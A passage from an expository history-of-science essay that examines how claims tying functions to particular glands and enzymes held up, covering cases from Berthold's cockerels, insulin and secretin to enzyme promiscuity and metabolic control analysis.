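2. *Put the gland back*, preferably somewhere else in the body. If the animal recovers, neither the surgery nor the loss of the gland's old nerves explains the deficit. The gland might still work either by adding something to the blood or by clearing a poison out of it.
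3. *Inject an extract* of the gland. If the extract replaces the gland, the gland probably adds something to the blood. But a crude extract contains a great many substances, and it may change the measurements merely by making the animal ill.
4. *Isolate the substance* and show that it works alone, in roughly the amount that the gland releases.

None of the early investigators completed all four.

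### Berthold's cockerels

Poultry farmers had been carrying out the first step for centuries by castrating cockerels. The resulting capons grow heavy, keep a small comb and seldom crow or fight. In 1849 Arnold Adolph Berthold, a professor of medicine at Göttingen, reported the second step in an article about six cockerels. In one experiment, he moved testes from some birds into the abdominal cavities of others, which then crowed, fought, and grew combs and wattles like ordinary cockerels.

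In *Berthold, Arnold Adolphe*, Marc Klein infers from the text that Berthold was preoccupied with nerves thought to sustain the body's tissues. If the testes acted through such nerves, moving the testes should have had the same effect as castration. Berthold argued that the grafted testes had lost their original nerves, so the testes must act on the blood, and the blood on the whole organism. He added that the nervous system is a considerable part of that organism, so he did not deny that nerves help produce crowing and fighting.

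Accounts conflict on whether others reproduced Berthold's result. Alan Rogol, writing for the Pediatric Endocrine Society in 2024, says that Rudolf Wagner, the head of Berthold's department, could not. An old report titled *Physiology* says that Wagner did, in a young cock that developed a comb and crowed, and that Schwann failed because his graft slowly dissolved and the bird became a capon. If the report is right, Schwann's failure supports Berthold, since the bird lost its male features along with its graft. Either way, hardly anybody followed up the work until 1905, when Nussbaum analysed it and repeated it in amphibians.

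The remaining two steps came much later. McGee in 1927, and Gallagher and Koch in 1934, modified Berthold's experiment by using alcohol extracts of testis instead of grafts. In 1935, Ernst Laqueur's group in Amsterdam isolated testosterone from bulls' testes, 86 years after Berthold's paper.

Geneticists have since tested Berthold's claim by breeding chickens without a working androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts on cells (Lengyel, Rudra and colleagues, 2024, *Unveiling the critical role of androgen receptor signaling in avian sexual development*). The roosters had testes and normal levels of testosterone, but their combs weighed 0.3 grams on average, compared with 42.5 grams in ordinary roosters. The researchers also put testosterone implants into week-old male chicks. Chicks with one working copy of the receptor gene were crowing within days, while chicks with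 none never crowed, though each group had only three birds. Body size, spurs and the long tail feathers developed without the receptor. Berthold had reported on comb, wattles and voice, which do depend on the hormone, and he might have drawn the opposite conclusion if he had looked at spurs instead.

Ioannidis, Taylor and colleagues (2021) pose a more serious challenge to the idea that the testes make a rooster. In *Primary sex determination in birds depends on DMRT1 dosage*, they argue that birds' cells have their own sexual identity and that sex hormones do not significantly influence secondary sexual features. Genetically male chickens whose gonads were experimentally changed to ovaries still grow all the ornaments of a rooster. This seems hard to reconcile with the shrunken combs of the birds that lacked the receptor. But Lengyel and colleagues found that testosterone also rises in hens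 as they mature, so a genetic male's ovary may make enough of it for a comb to grow. If so, the comb needs testosterone, which can come from either gonad.

### Dogs without a pancreas

The pancreas was a harder case because it has two functions. One is to release digestive juice into the gut through a duct. Josef von Mering was studying how the pancreas helps to digest fat when he met Oskar Minkowski in a Strasbourg library in April 1889. According to *The Nobel Prize of Physiology or Medicine, 1923*, Minkowski suggested removing the whole organ, von Mering thought the operation impossible, and they agreed that same day that Minkowski would try it on a dog. Minkowski then repeated the operation on three more dogs. Two died, but the third survived and developed the signs of severe diabetes. In less than 48 hours it was drinking heavily and passing large amounts of sugary urine, and over the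 following weeks it lost weight however much it ate.

According to an 1890 notice in *The Memphis Journal of the Medical Sciences*, Minkowski tied the pancreatic duct, which kept digestive juice from the gut but did not cause diabetes. This ruled out a lack of juice as the cause of the dog's illness, an explanation that would not have required the pancreas to release anything into the blood. He also found that he had to remove the entire pancreas to produce the disease, because a remnant prevented it whether or not it was still connected to the duct.

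The other rival explanation involved nerves. According to a timeline in *The Discovery of Insulin*, Nikolaus Friedreich suggested in 1875 that diseases of the pancreas lead to diabetes indirectly, through the celiac plexus, a cluster of nerves behind the stomach. A surgeon removing a dog's pancreas could easily damage that plexus. Grafts by Minkowski and Emmanuel Hédon answered this objection. *The Current Status of Allogenic Islet Cell Transplantation* describes how Hédon transplanted pieces of a dog's own pancreas under its skin and removed the rest. The dog lived as long as the graft had a good blood supply. When he took the graft out, sugar quickly appeared in the urine and the dog died. Removing a graft from under the skin does not disturb the nerves behind the stomach, so Friedreich's theory cannot explain this decline.

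A failed graft is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the grafted tissue may not have survived. In 1893 Watson-Williams put pieces of sheep's pancreas under the skin of a 13-year-old with advanced diabetes, who died a few days later. This discouraged others from pursuing the pancreas as the source of the disease, even though foreign tissue seldom survives in a human body without drugs to suppress the immune system.

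Minkowski attributed the diabetes to the loss of an unknown function of the pancreas that the body needs to use up sugar. He also thought the pancreas might be only one link in a chain of sugar metabolism, though he admitted he had no positive proof. His grafts could not show whether the pancreas added something to the blood or removed something from it.

### A loop of gut without nerves

When stomach acid enters the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, the pancreas starts to secrete digestive juice. Ivan Pavlov explained this as a reflex, with nerves carrying the signal from the gut to the pancreas. This was reasonable, because Carl Ludwig had already traced a nerve pathway from the lining of the mouth through the central nervous system to the glands. According to the review *Stomach and Intestines*, physiologists generally assumed that the rest of the digestive tract worked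 the same way.

Wertheimer and Popielski then independently found that the pancreas still responded to acid when the central nervous system could not affect it. They concluded that the reflex must be "peripheral", running through nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord. The gut has many such cells, so this was a reasonable way to preserve the reflex theory, but it also meant that cutting a few more nerves might never settle the question.

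In January 1902 the London physiologists William Bayliss and Ernest Starling tried a more drastic operation. They tied off both ends of a loop of a dog's jejunum, the part of the intestine beyond the duodenum, and cut every nerve to it that they could find, leaving only blood vessels to connect it to the rest of the dog. Acid in the duodenum made the pancreas secrete for some minutes, as usual. When the flow had died down, they put a little acid into the isolated loop, and to their surprise the pancreas secreted just as strongly. *Secretin and the exposition of hormonal control* (Hirst, 2004) quotes a colleague who happened to be there.

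A sceptic could suspect that a few nerve fibres had survived along the walls of the blood vessels. To rule this out, Starling immediately cut off another piece of jejunum, rubbed its lining with sand and weak acid, filtered the result and injected it into a vein. The pancreas responded even more strongly than before, and this time no nerve from the gut could have carried the signal. Bayliss and Starling called the active substance secretin. According to a 1902 notice headed *Medicine*, they thought the acid split it off from an inactive precursor in the gut's lining.

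Their extract also lowered the dog's blood pressure, which might have misled them, because a change in circulation might by itself make a gland secrete. But according to a passage from their summary in *Paracrinicity*, they were able to prepare secretin without the pressure-lowering substance, so the two effects had different causes. Wertheimer later found further evidence for a messenger in the blood. He led blood from one dog's intestinal veins into another dog's bloodstream, put acid into the first dog's duodenum, and saw the second dog's pancreas secrete.

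Bayliss and Starling showed that secretin is sufficient to stimulate the pancreas and that the nerves to the loop are not necessary. This did not justify the 1902 notice's conclusion that there was "nothing reflex about the process". They had not removed the upper gut to see how much the pancreas can do without secretin, and the experiment did not show that nerves play no part in an intact dog. Physiologists now accept that both nerves and secretin stimulate the pancreas. The experiment did refute Pavlov's assumption that a signal between two organs has to travel along nerves. Chemical messengers of this new class were soon named hormones, from the Greek for setting in motion.

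### Insulin

Researchers had a working secretin extract within an afternoon, but a working pancreatic extract came more than thirty years after Minkowski first removed a dog's pancreas. Scientists in several countries made pancreatic extracts in that time, and some had promising results, but *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty*, a joint history of insulin and leptin, concludes that none was definitive. A toxic extract can hide a real benefit by killing the animal before the benefit shows, or it can mimic one by making a dog too ill to eat, which reduces the sugar in its urine.

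*100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin* describes how Eugène Gley showed in 1891 that the digestive tissue of the pancreas could waste away without causing diabetes. This pointed to the islets, small clusters of cells that Paul Langerhans had noticed in 1869 without knowing what they did. In 1920 Frederick Banting, a surgeon in Ontario, guessed that earlier extracts had failed because digestive enzymes destroyed the hormone during preparation. He proposed to tie a dog's pancreatic ducts, wait until the digestive tissue had degenerated, and make the extract from what remained.

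Banting and Charles Best worked on this in Toronto from June to November 1921. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* counts at least 75 doses of extract in their first paper, which reported that the extract lowered the blood sugar of dogs without a pancreas. The guess behind the plan was largely mistaken, because extracts of fresh pancreas do not digest protein, as Rudolf Heidenhain had shown in 1875. The enzymes become active only later. The team soon used alcohol to obtain good extracts from whole ox pancreas, and gave up tying ducts.

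In January 1922 the Toronto doctors injected a pancreatic extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old dying of diabetes. It lowered his blood sugar only a little and caused an abscess. The biochemist James Collip then removed most of the impurities, and twelve days after the first injection the doctors tried again. The boy's blood sugar fell to nearly normal and he visibly improved. Since the purer extract worked better and did less harm, the benefit could hardly have come from its toxic effects. The injection had also replaced the gland's missing function, so the pancreas must supply something and not merely clean the blood. In 1926 John Jacob Abel crystallized insulin, which was the fourth step.

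### Brown-Séquard's injections

In the same spring that Minkowski was removing pancreases, Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard announced in Paris that he had made himself younger. He was 72 and one of the most respected physiologists in Europe. The 1889 editorial *The Brown-Sequard Fluide Testiculaire* reprints an account of his method. He crushed the fresh testes of dogs and guinea pigs, added a little distilled water, filtered the mixture and injected about one cubic centimetre at a time under his skin. He had been able to stand at his laboratory work for half an hour a day, but after the second injection he stood for three and a quarter hours. His grip strengthened by six or seven kilograms, his bowels worked better, and he found it easier to think.

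The reasoning behind the treatment was much like Berthold's. Men castrated in childhood were supposedly weak in body and mind, so Brown-Séquard reasoned that the testes must supply something that sustains vigour, and that an old man might benefit from a fresh supply. But he had skipped the first step, removing the gland. He still had his testes, and there was no independent evidence that he was tired because he lacked something they produced. In 1875 he had injected sperm into about a dozen old dogs, and he took success in one of them as confirmation.

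To his credit, he raised the main objection himself, that the effects might come from suggestion, and asked other physiologists to repeat the experiment. Cussons, Walsh and colleagues (2002), in *Brown-Séquard revisited*, add that he had also tried a kind of control. Three other men, aged 54 to 68, felt better after injections of extract, while two who were injected with water did not. Five people are far too few for such a comparison, especially when the outcome is how energetic someone feels.

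Cussons and colleagues settled the matter by making the extract again. They took testes from five dogs that a veterinary surgery had castrated, followed Brown-Séquard's recipe as closely as they could, and measured the testosterone. The average was 112 micrograms per litre, which means 112 nanograms in each one-millilitre injection. He gave himself five injections of dog extract over three days, so his average dose was

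5 × 112 ÷ 3 ≈ 186 nanograms a day.

A healthy man secretes about 6 milligrams a day, more than 30,000 times as much. The extracts varied widely, but even the richest of the five, from a Great Dane, would have given a dose over 15,000 times too small. They contained so little because the testes release testosterone as they make it and store very little, and because testosterone hardly dissolves in water.

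So Brown-Séquard's improvement was a placebo effect and a false rescue, since his extract could not have replaced the secretion of a testis. He measured strength and endurance, which depend on how hard a person tries, whereas the main evidence in Toronto was the dogs' blood sugar, which expectations do not lower.

His report nonetheless helped start a fashion for "organotherapy", in which doctors treated all sorts of complaints with extracts of testis, spleen, liver and even spinal cord. Brown-Séquard was right that the testes release something important into the blood, although his experiment gave no reason to believe or doubt it. His case shows that a claim can be right even when the first evidence for it is bad.

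### More hormones and more glands

Some organs make more than one hormone, and researchers began to find evidence of this almost at once. In 1903 the physiologist Fleig put acid into an isolated loop of one dog's intestine and transfused blood from the loop into another dog, whose flow of bile increased. *Cholecystokinin and the hormone concept* explains that nobody could tell at first whether secretin or a new substance had caused the increase. In 1928 researchers identified a separate hormone from the same stretch of gut, cholecystokinin, which empties the gallbladder. The islets of the pancreas likewise contain several kinds of cell. Beta cells make insulin, and alpha cells make glucagon, which has the opposite effect on blood sugar.

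A more important revision was the finding that hormones from the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, control the output of the pituitary, which people used to call the master gland. The pituitary is a small gland just below the hypothalamus, and its own hormones act on the testes, ovaries, thyroid and adrenals. In 1952 Geoffrey Harris and Dora Jacobsohn removed the pituitary from female rats and grafted new pituitary tissue under the brain. Grafts directly beneath the hypothalamus restored the rats' reproductive cycles, but grafts a short distance away, under another part of the brain, did not. Unlike the testes Berthold transplanted, the pituitary needs to be where blood carrying hormones from the hypothalamus can reach it.

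The nervous system, which Berthold excluded as the link between a cockerel's testes and the rest of its body, largely determines how much testosterone the testes release. *Brain-Derived Steroids, Behavior and Endocrine Conflicts Across Life History Stages in Birds* describes the sequence in a bird defending its territory in spring. Nerve cells in the brain respond to a rival, and the hypothalamus alters its release of hormones. The pituitary then secretes luteinizing hormone, which travels in the blood to the testes and makes them secrete testosterone. The testosterone acts on the brain cells that produce aggression.

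Organs that nobody had classed as glands also turned out to secrete hormones. In 1981 Adolfo de Bold and his colleagues injected rats with an extract of the heart's upper chambers, the atria, and the rats promptly excreted far more salt and water. An extract of the lower chambers did not have this effect. The active substance is now called atrial natriuretic peptide. In 1994 Jeffrey Friedman's laboratory identified the gene that is defective in a strain of extremely fat mice. Fat cells use this gene to make the hormone leptin, and injections of leptin made the mice eat less and lose weight. Experimenters cannot cleanly remove all of an animal's fat, so mice with the defective gene took the place of animals whose gland had been removed.

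### Does insulin or glucagon cause diabetes?

Roger Unger and his colleagues argued that an excess of glucagon, a pancreatic hormone that makes the liver release sugar into the blood, matters more in diabetes than a lack of insulin. *Role of Glucagon and Its Receptor in the Pathogenesis of Diabetes* gives their reasons. Glucagon is high in every form of diabetes, and blocking insulin inside a normal pancreas makes the pancreas release much more glucagon. Drugs that suppress glucagon can also suppress the symptoms of diabetes even when insulin is absent.

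This is consistent with Minkowski's results. His dogs lost their alpha cells along with their beta cells and still became severely diabetic, but dogs also make glucagon in the stomach, so his operation did not eliminate it.

The best evidence for Unger's side came from mice without a glucagon receptor. Researchers injected these mice and ordinary mice with streptozotocin, a drug that poisons beta cells. The ordinary mice became diabetic and died within six weeks, but *Glucagon secretion and signaling in the development of diabetes* reports that the mice without the receptor had none of the usual signs of the disease. When the researchers used a virus to restore the receptor temporarily, the mice's blood sugar rose, and it fell again once the receptor was gone. This result is unusually convincing because the same animals became diabetic when the receptor was restored and recovered when it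 disappeared.

The mice in the earlier work may have compensated for lacking the receptor since conception, and the drug may not have destroyed all of their beta cells. Damond, Thorel and colleagues (2016) tested both possibilities in *Blockade of glucagon signaling prevents or reverses diabetes onset only if residual β-cells persist*. They bred mice that lacked the glucagon receptor and had beta cells sensitive to diphtheria toxin. In these mice, streptozotocin reduced the insulin in the pancreas by 70 to 80 percent, and the toxin reduced it by 98 to 99 percent. After the toxin, mice without the receptor became severely diabetic, though rather more slowly than mice with it, and they died unless they received insulin.

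To test whether leftover insulin had protected the earlier mice, Damond and colleagues repeated the streptozotocin treatment and then gave a drug that blocks the insulin receptor. Mice without the glucagon receptor, which had been healthy until then, developed very high blood sugar. The researchers also gave an antibody against the glucagon receptor to normal adult mice, which had not had the chance to compensate for a missing receptor while growing up. The antibody did not prevent diabetes after streptozotocin. In mice that were already diabetic, it lowered blood sugar substantially if they had received a moderate dose of streptozotocin, but hardly helped if they had received a high dose.

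Damond and colleagues' findings still leave glucagon a role when enough insulin remains. A mouse with a fifth or more of its insulin left can be healthy or diabetic depending on whether glucagon acts on its liver, but a mouse with only one or two percent left is diabetic either way. Unger's claim that losing the beta cells does not in itself cause diabetes therefore fails when the loss is nearly complete, though his weaker claim that glucagon makes diabetes worse has held up. *Glucagon resistance and metabolic-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that drugs that block the glucagon receptor lowered blood sugar in early trials in people with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make insulin. *Insulin and Glucagon* mentions unwelcome side effects on the liver and on cholesterol.

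### Secretion and control

Both sides in this dispute accepted that beta cells secrete insulin and alpha cells secrete glucagon. They disagreed about what each hormone does to blood sugar. The claim that a gland secretes a hormone is different from the claim that it controls a function, and the two kinds of claim have not held up equally well.

An experimenter can check the claim that a gland secretes a hormone by examining the gland and the blood that leaves it. The claim that a gland controls a function is harder to check because it depends on everything else that affects the function, including organs nobody has looked at yet. It also tends to imply that no other gland has a comparable influence, which the first section called exclusivity. Secretion claims are usually about what that section called sufficiency.

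Even the secretion claims have small exceptions. When Damond and colleagues destroyed nearly all of a mouse's beta cells, some alpha cells began to make insulin. Most of the pancreas makes digestive juice, and only the islets make insulin. That counts here as added detail, because saying that an organ releases a substance does not imply that all its cells do, though a strict grader might say the pancreas claim has narrowed.

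| Claim | What later work did to it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The testes release a substance that acts through the blood | Chemists isolated testosterone; chickens that cannot respond to it lack combs and do not crow | Intact |
| The pancreas releases a substance that the body needs to use sugar | Toronto's extracts replaced it in dogs and people; Abel crystallized it | Intact |
| The lining of the upper gut releases a substance that makes the pancreas secrete | Blood from one dog's gut has the same effect in another dog | Intact |
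| The testes control a cockerel's male features | Comb, wattles and crowing need testosterone; spurs, tail feathers and body size do not | Narrowed |
| Acid in the gut acts on the pancreas through the blood and not through nerves | Secretin works without nerves, but nerves also stimulate the pancreas | Narrowed |
| The pancreas controls blood sugar through insulin | Insulin and glucagon act against each other, largely on the liver | Absorbed into a larger mechanism |
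| The pituitary controls the other glands | It does so under the influence of the hypothalamus, and not for every gland | Absorbed into a larger mechanism |
| A watery extract of testis restores an old man's vigour | The extract contains almost no testosterone | Did not survive |

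## Does each reaction have its own enzyme?

An enzyme is a catalyst made by living cells. It speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. By 1926, biochemists had been assigning reactions to enzymes for decades. These were unusual localization claims, because the part that performs the function is a type of molecule, not a region of the body. But nobody had convincingly purified an enzyme, and some chemists doubted that enzymes were definite substances. That year, the American biochemist James Sumner crystallized urease, an enzyme that breaks down urea.

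The idea that particular enzymes fit particular reactions owed much to Emil Fischer. In 1894 he reported on two compounds of glucose that contain the same atoms in the same order and differ only in the direction of one bond. An extract of yeast split one but not the other, while emulsin, an extract of almonds, did the opposite. Fischer compared an enzyme and its substrate, the substance it acts on, to a lock and key.

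Fischer's extracts were mixtures, though, and "emulsin" was a name for whatever in the almonds did the splitting. Such a name could cover several substances, as happened with "zymase", the supposed single agent of fermentation in yeast. Catalysis also might not have belonged to any particular substance. Many enzyme solutions are colloids, suspensions of very large particles, and some chemists believed that colloids had a chemistry of their own.

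### Crystals from jack beans

The most influential sceptic was Richard Willstätter, who had won the 1915 Nobel Prize for his work on chlorophyll. According to the biographical entry *Sumner, James Batcheller*, Willstätter thought that enzymes were small molecules that stuck to large carriers such as proteins. His purest preparations still catalysed reactions when the usual chemical tests found no protein in them. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a single enzyme molecule can convert thousands of substrate molecules, so an amount of protein too small for those tests to detect can still produce a measurable reaction.

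In his Nobel lecture, *The chemical nature of enzymes* (1946), Sumner recalls that he set out to isolate an enzyme in 1917 with little time, money or equipment, and that several people told him the project was foolish. He chose urease because he could measure its activity accurately, and because the agent that splits a substance as simple as urea was likely to be a single enzyme, not a mixture. Jack beans were also a rich source, with about sixteen times as much urease as soybeans. He extracted ground beans with diluted alcohol and, having no ice chest, left the cylinders on a window ledge, hoping for cold weather. In 1926 he tried diluted acetone instead and chilled the extract overnight in a newly bought ice chest. In the morning he saw tiny crystals under the microscope. They dissolved in water, gave the chemical reactions of a protein and had very high urease activity.

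Sumner gave four reasons for thinking that the crystals were the enzyme. The urease became 700 to 1,400 times purer when the crystals formed, and they could contain 40 percent or more of the urease in the filtered extract. Recrystallizing them made the urease purer still. Traces of mercuric chloride or formaldehyde in the bean meal both inactivated the urease and prevented the crystals from appearing.

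Willstätter's students replied that the crystals merely carried the enzyme. Sumner's four observations do not exclude this, because a small molecule that binds tightly to a protein would crystallize with it, and a poison might detach the molecule. Later work made the reply harder to defend. Pepsin, a stomach enzyme, broke down the crystalline protein and destroyed its activity at the same rate. Rabbits injected with the crystals made antibodies that bound to urease, and a few seconds in acid destroyed both the protein's activity and its ability to bind these antibodies. The German biochemists Kubowitz and Haas found that the crystals absorb exactly the wavelengths of ultraviolet light that destroy the enzyme.

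John Northrop of the Rockefeller Institute did even more to change opinion. Around 1920, according to Chemistry Explained's *John Northrop*, he had repeated an earlier isolation of a protein from gastric juice but could not crystallize it. Sumner's success encouraged him to try again, and in 1930 he obtained crystals of pepsin. One of the ways he tested whether the crystals were a mixture was to measure their solubility. A pure substance dissolves up to a fixed concentration, however much solid is added. If some of the protein has something else attached to it, adding more solid will usually change the proportions in the solution, and so the activity per gram of dissolved protein. Northrop found no sign of a mixture.

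Northrop and Moses Kunitz soon crystallized trypsin and chymotrypsin, two digestive enzymes from the pancreas. These were different proteins, so anyone who still believed in small active molecules had to suppose that each molecule needed its own special carrier to work, which would make the carrier part of the catalyst. The opponents gave way gradually, "Willstätter last of all", according to a biographical note on the crystallography site IYCr2014. The carrier theory became untenable in 1969, when Bernd Gutte and Bruce Merrifield built the enzyme ribonuclease from amino acids. Their product catalysed the right reaction, and no cell had been involved that could have supplied a hidden active molecule.

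Willstätter was partly right about some enzymes. Hugo Theorell separated a yellow enzyme from yeast into a protein and a small molecule related to vitamin B2, then recombined them in fixed proportions. Sumner had thought that enzymes of urease's type were only protein, but chemists discovered in 1975 that urease contains nickel. Sumner's broader statement that all enzymes are proteins also needs an exception, since some RNA molecules catalyse reactions. His claim that the protein in his crystals splits urea still holds.

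### Several enzymes for one reaction

Urease is a definite substance, but this does not show that every reaction has exactly one enzyme. If each reaction had only one enzyme, removing that enzyme would always stop the reaction. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is convenient for testing this because it can make all twenty amino acids in its proteins from sugar and salts. A mutant that has lost an indispensable enzyme for making one of them stops growing when given only sugar and salts.

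Lindahl, Berruga-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, deleted two genes, *metL* and *thrA*, whose enzymes catalyse the same steps in a pathway that begins with the amino acid aspartate. The bacteria grew when either gene was deleted, but not when both were. Biochemists call such enzymes isozymes. *L-Alanine Prototrophic Suppressors Emerge from L-Alanine Auxotroph through Stress-Induced Mutagenesis* explains that *E. coli* also has three isozymes that make alanine. Each isozyme can catalyse the reaction, but none is necessary or exclusive, so seeing no effect after deleting one does not show that it has no role in making alanine.

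Other reactions need more than one protein. *E. coli* carries out the fifth step in making the amino acid histidine with a complex of two proteins, HisH and HisF, which takes nitrogen from the amino acid glutamine. HisH has no activity by itself, but HisF can carry out the step alone if it takes nitrogen from ammonia. Lindahl and colleagues deleted the gene for HisH and then looked for rare mutants that could grow again. Four of the five they found had 10 to 30 copies of a stretch of the chromosome that includes the gene for HisF. When the researchers deleted that gene as well, no such mutants appeared. The bacteria therefore normally use both proteins for this step, although HisF alone can be sufficient if there is enough of it.

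### Several reactions for one enzyme

Fischer's lock-and-key model also implies that each enzyme acts on only one substrate, but many enzymes act on several. In *Network context and selection in the evolution to enzyme specificity*, Nam, Lewis and colleagues (2012) examined a computer model of all the known chemical reactions in *E. coli*. They counted an enzyme as a specialist if it catalyses one reaction on one substrate in the living cell, and as a generalist if it acts on a variety of substrates. Generalists made up 37 percent of the enzymes and catalysed 65 percent of the reactions.

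The specialist enzymes were more often essential to the cell, and more material passed through their reactions. Nam and colleagues infer that some enzymes become specific because of the demands of the network, while others remain generalists. If this is right, Fischer's picture works best for the reactions a cell most needs. A biochemist would also probably notice these reactions early, because losing them does obvious damage.

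Enzymes also have side activities, usually slow, that evolution did not select them for. Gruber, Sévin and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic discovery of enzyme promiscuity in Escherichia coli using in vitro metabolomics*, looked for these on a large scale. They purified 667 enzymes and added each to a concentrated extract of small molecules from *E. coli*. They took twelve samples over 15 minutes and used a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by mass, to see which substances disappeared or built up.

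Gruber and colleagues found unexpected changes for 76 enzymes, or 11 percent. Biochemists had regarded 46 of these as specific. One of the 76, CobC, showed neither of the two reactions listed for it, though the instrument could not have detected one of them. Instead, a form of vitamin B2 called flavin mononucleotide disappeared and ordinary vitamin B2 accumulated. The researchers then mixed CobC with pure flavin mononucleotide and saw the same reaction.

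They did not check most of their findings in this way. They reconstructed 22 complete reactions and confirmed four by experiment. Their statistical threshold implies that about a third of the hits are false. But the method also missed most of the reactions biochemists already knew, and 94 percent of the enzymes showed none of their known activity. The 11 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how common side activities are, and the true figure may well be much higher. A reaction that appears in a concentrated extract may also be too slow to matter in a living cell.

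Tests of one enzyme family on many possible substrates find more substrates per enzyme. *Toward the Chemoenzymatic Synthesis of DNA-Encoded Libraries*, a review, describes a screen of 217 related enzymes against 167 phosphate compounds. Fifty of the enzymes acted on more than 41 compounds each, and the least selective acted on 143. A cell contains far fewer of these compounds at once than were screened, so an enzyme that acts on many of them in the laboratory can still catalyze mainly one reaction in the cell.

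Some enzymes also have a second, quite different job. The biochemist Constance Jeffery named these moonlighting proteins in 1999. Su, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *PlantMP*, define them as single protein chains that can perform two or more distinct functions, and list 110 in plants. Abrusán and Zelezniak (2025), in *Structural variability of multifunctional proteins indicates frequent stochastic evolution of protein oligomers*, collected 759 from two databases. One example they give is certain peroxidases, which are enzymes when two copies join together. When ten copies join, they become chaperones, which help other proteins to fold. Estimates of the share of human proteins that moonlight range from 3 percent to more than 30 percent. Researchers usually discover a second function by accident, so nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

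Removing a moonlighting enzyme, which has a second function besides catalysis, can mislead an experimenter. The cell loses both functions, so some of the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the reaction. The original claim that the enzyme catalyzes the reaction is still true, but the enzyme is not specific to that reaction.

### Can another enzyme take over?

Because enzymes have so many side activities, a cell that loses one enzyme might manage with another. Patrick, Quandt and colleagues (2007), in *Multicopy Suppression Underpins Metabolic Evolvability*, tested this in *E. coli* strains that each lacked one gene. They gave each strain extra copies of other genes so that it would overproduce the corresponding proteins. Lindahl and colleagues count 62 strains in that work that could not grow because they had lost a gene for making amino acids. Of these, 11 could grow when they had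 extra copies of some other gene.

Lindahl and colleagues spread very large numbers of bacteria, with no added genes, on plates without the amino acid the bacteria could not make. After five days, they looked for colonies that could grow because of a mutation, and found them in 10 of 59 strains. Together, the two studies found a way to compensate for the missing gene in only 15 strains.

The rescued strain without *serB* shows how one enzyme can cover for another. It lacks the enzyme that completes the amino acid serine. The researchers examined five rescued mutants, and each had a change likely to increase production of a group of enzymes that make histidine. One of these, HisB, normally acts on a similar-looking molecule. After the researchers deleted the gene for HisB, they could no longer obtain rescued mutants. HisB apparently also does the missing serine step, but too slowly to rescue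 the strain at its usual level.

Most rescued strains grew poorly, increasing in the first 24 hours by at most a tenth as much as normal bacteria. Three of the ten strains had lost a regulatory gene rather than an enzyme, so they don't show one enzyme replacing another. When Lindahl and colleagues put the original gene back into each strain that mutation had failed to rescue, every one grew again. For most of these reactions, then, the assigned enzyme has no ready substitute.

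But 59 strains without a ready substitute cannot show how often enzymes are irreplaceable in general, because the experiment included only strains that had stopped growing after losing one gene. Strains lacking *metL* or *thrA* did not qualify because their isozymes kept them alive.

The claim that each reaction has its own enzyme has therefore narrowed. For a great many reactions, biochemists can name one protein, or a small group, that does nearly all the catalysis under ordinary conditions. They can no longer assume that this protein does nothing else or that no other protein could catalyze the reaction.

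### Looking for the slowest step

Cells arrange reactions in pathways, in which the product of one enzyme is the substrate of the next. Many biochemists expected each pathway to have one "rate-limiting" enzyme that controls the flux, the rate at which material passes through the pathway. This idea resembles the botanist Frederick Blackman's 1905 principle that when several factors affect a process, the slowest one sets the pace.

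Phosphofructokinase became a favourite candidate for the enzyme that controls glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose. Its reaction hardly runs backwards, and ATP, the cell's main energy carrier and a product of the pathway, inhibits it, so it looked like a valve that the cell closes when it has enough energy.

"Slowest step" is confusing, however, because every step of an unbranched pathway runs at the same rate in a steady state, when the amounts of the intermediate substances are constant. If the rates differed, some intermediate would pile up or run out. Porteous (2004) makes this point in *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics* when explaining the work of Henrik Kacser and James Burns, who published a theory of control in Edinburgh in 1973. Reinhart Heinrich and Tom Rapoport independently arrived at much the same theory in Berlin.

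Kacser and Burns asked how much the flux changes if the amount of one enzyme changes slightly and everything else is free to adjust. Let *J* be the flux and *Eᵢ* the amount of enzyme *i*. The flux control coefficient of the enzyme is the fractional change in flux divided by the fractional change in enzyme:

*Cᵢ* = (∂*J*/*J*) ÷ (∂*Eᵢ*/*Eᵢ*)

If 1 percent more enzyme raises the flux by 0.6 percent, the coefficient is 0.6. A truly rate-limiting enzyme would have a coefficient of 1, and the other enzymes in a simple pathway would have coefficients of 0.

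According to the summation theorem, the coefficients of all the enzymes that affect the flux add up to one:

*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *Cₙ* = 1

The proof is short if each rate is proportional to the amount of its enzyme. If every enzyme increases by 1 percent, every reaction runs 1 percent faster at the same concentrations, so each intermediate is still made as fast as the next enzyme uses it. The pathway therefore stays in steady state, with 1 percent more flux. For such small changes, the total effect is the sum of the separate effects, so the coefficients add up to one. In branched pathways some coefficients can be negative, because an enzyme that diverts material into one branch reduces the flux in another.

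### Three steps in a row

In a hypothetical pathway, enzymes A, B and C catalyze steps whose resistances to flow are 6, 3 and 1, for a total of 10. Doubling the amount of an enzyme halves the resistance of its step. If the concentrations at both ends of the pathway are fixed, the flux is inversely proportional to the total resistance. This rule assumes that the enzymes are far from saturated and that no feedback acts on them.

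One percent more of enzyme A lowers its resistance by about 0.06, which is 0.6 percent of the total, so the flux rises by about 0.6 percent. A therefore has a coefficient of 0.6, and by the same reasoning B has 0.3 and C has 0.1. Larger changes give the following results.

| Change | Total resistance | Flux, compared with 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Double A | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 1.43 |
| Double B | 6 + 1.5 + 1 = 8.5 | 1.18 |
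| Double C | 6 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5 | 1.05 |
| Double all three | 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 2 |
| Ten times as much A | 0.6 + 3 + 1 = 4.6 | 2.17 |
| Halve C | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 0.91 |
| Remove A, B or C entirely | Infinite | 0 |

Enzyme A has more control over the flux than B and C together, and many biochemists would have called it rate-limiting. But doubling the amount of A raises the flux by only 43 percent, and even an unlimited amount would raise it to only 2.5 times its original value, because B and C would still limit it.

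The last row shows why ablation helped so little in this dispute. Removing any of the three enzymes stops the pathway completely, which makes C look as important as A. Ablation correctly shows that each enzyme is necessary, but control is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires small or graded changes.

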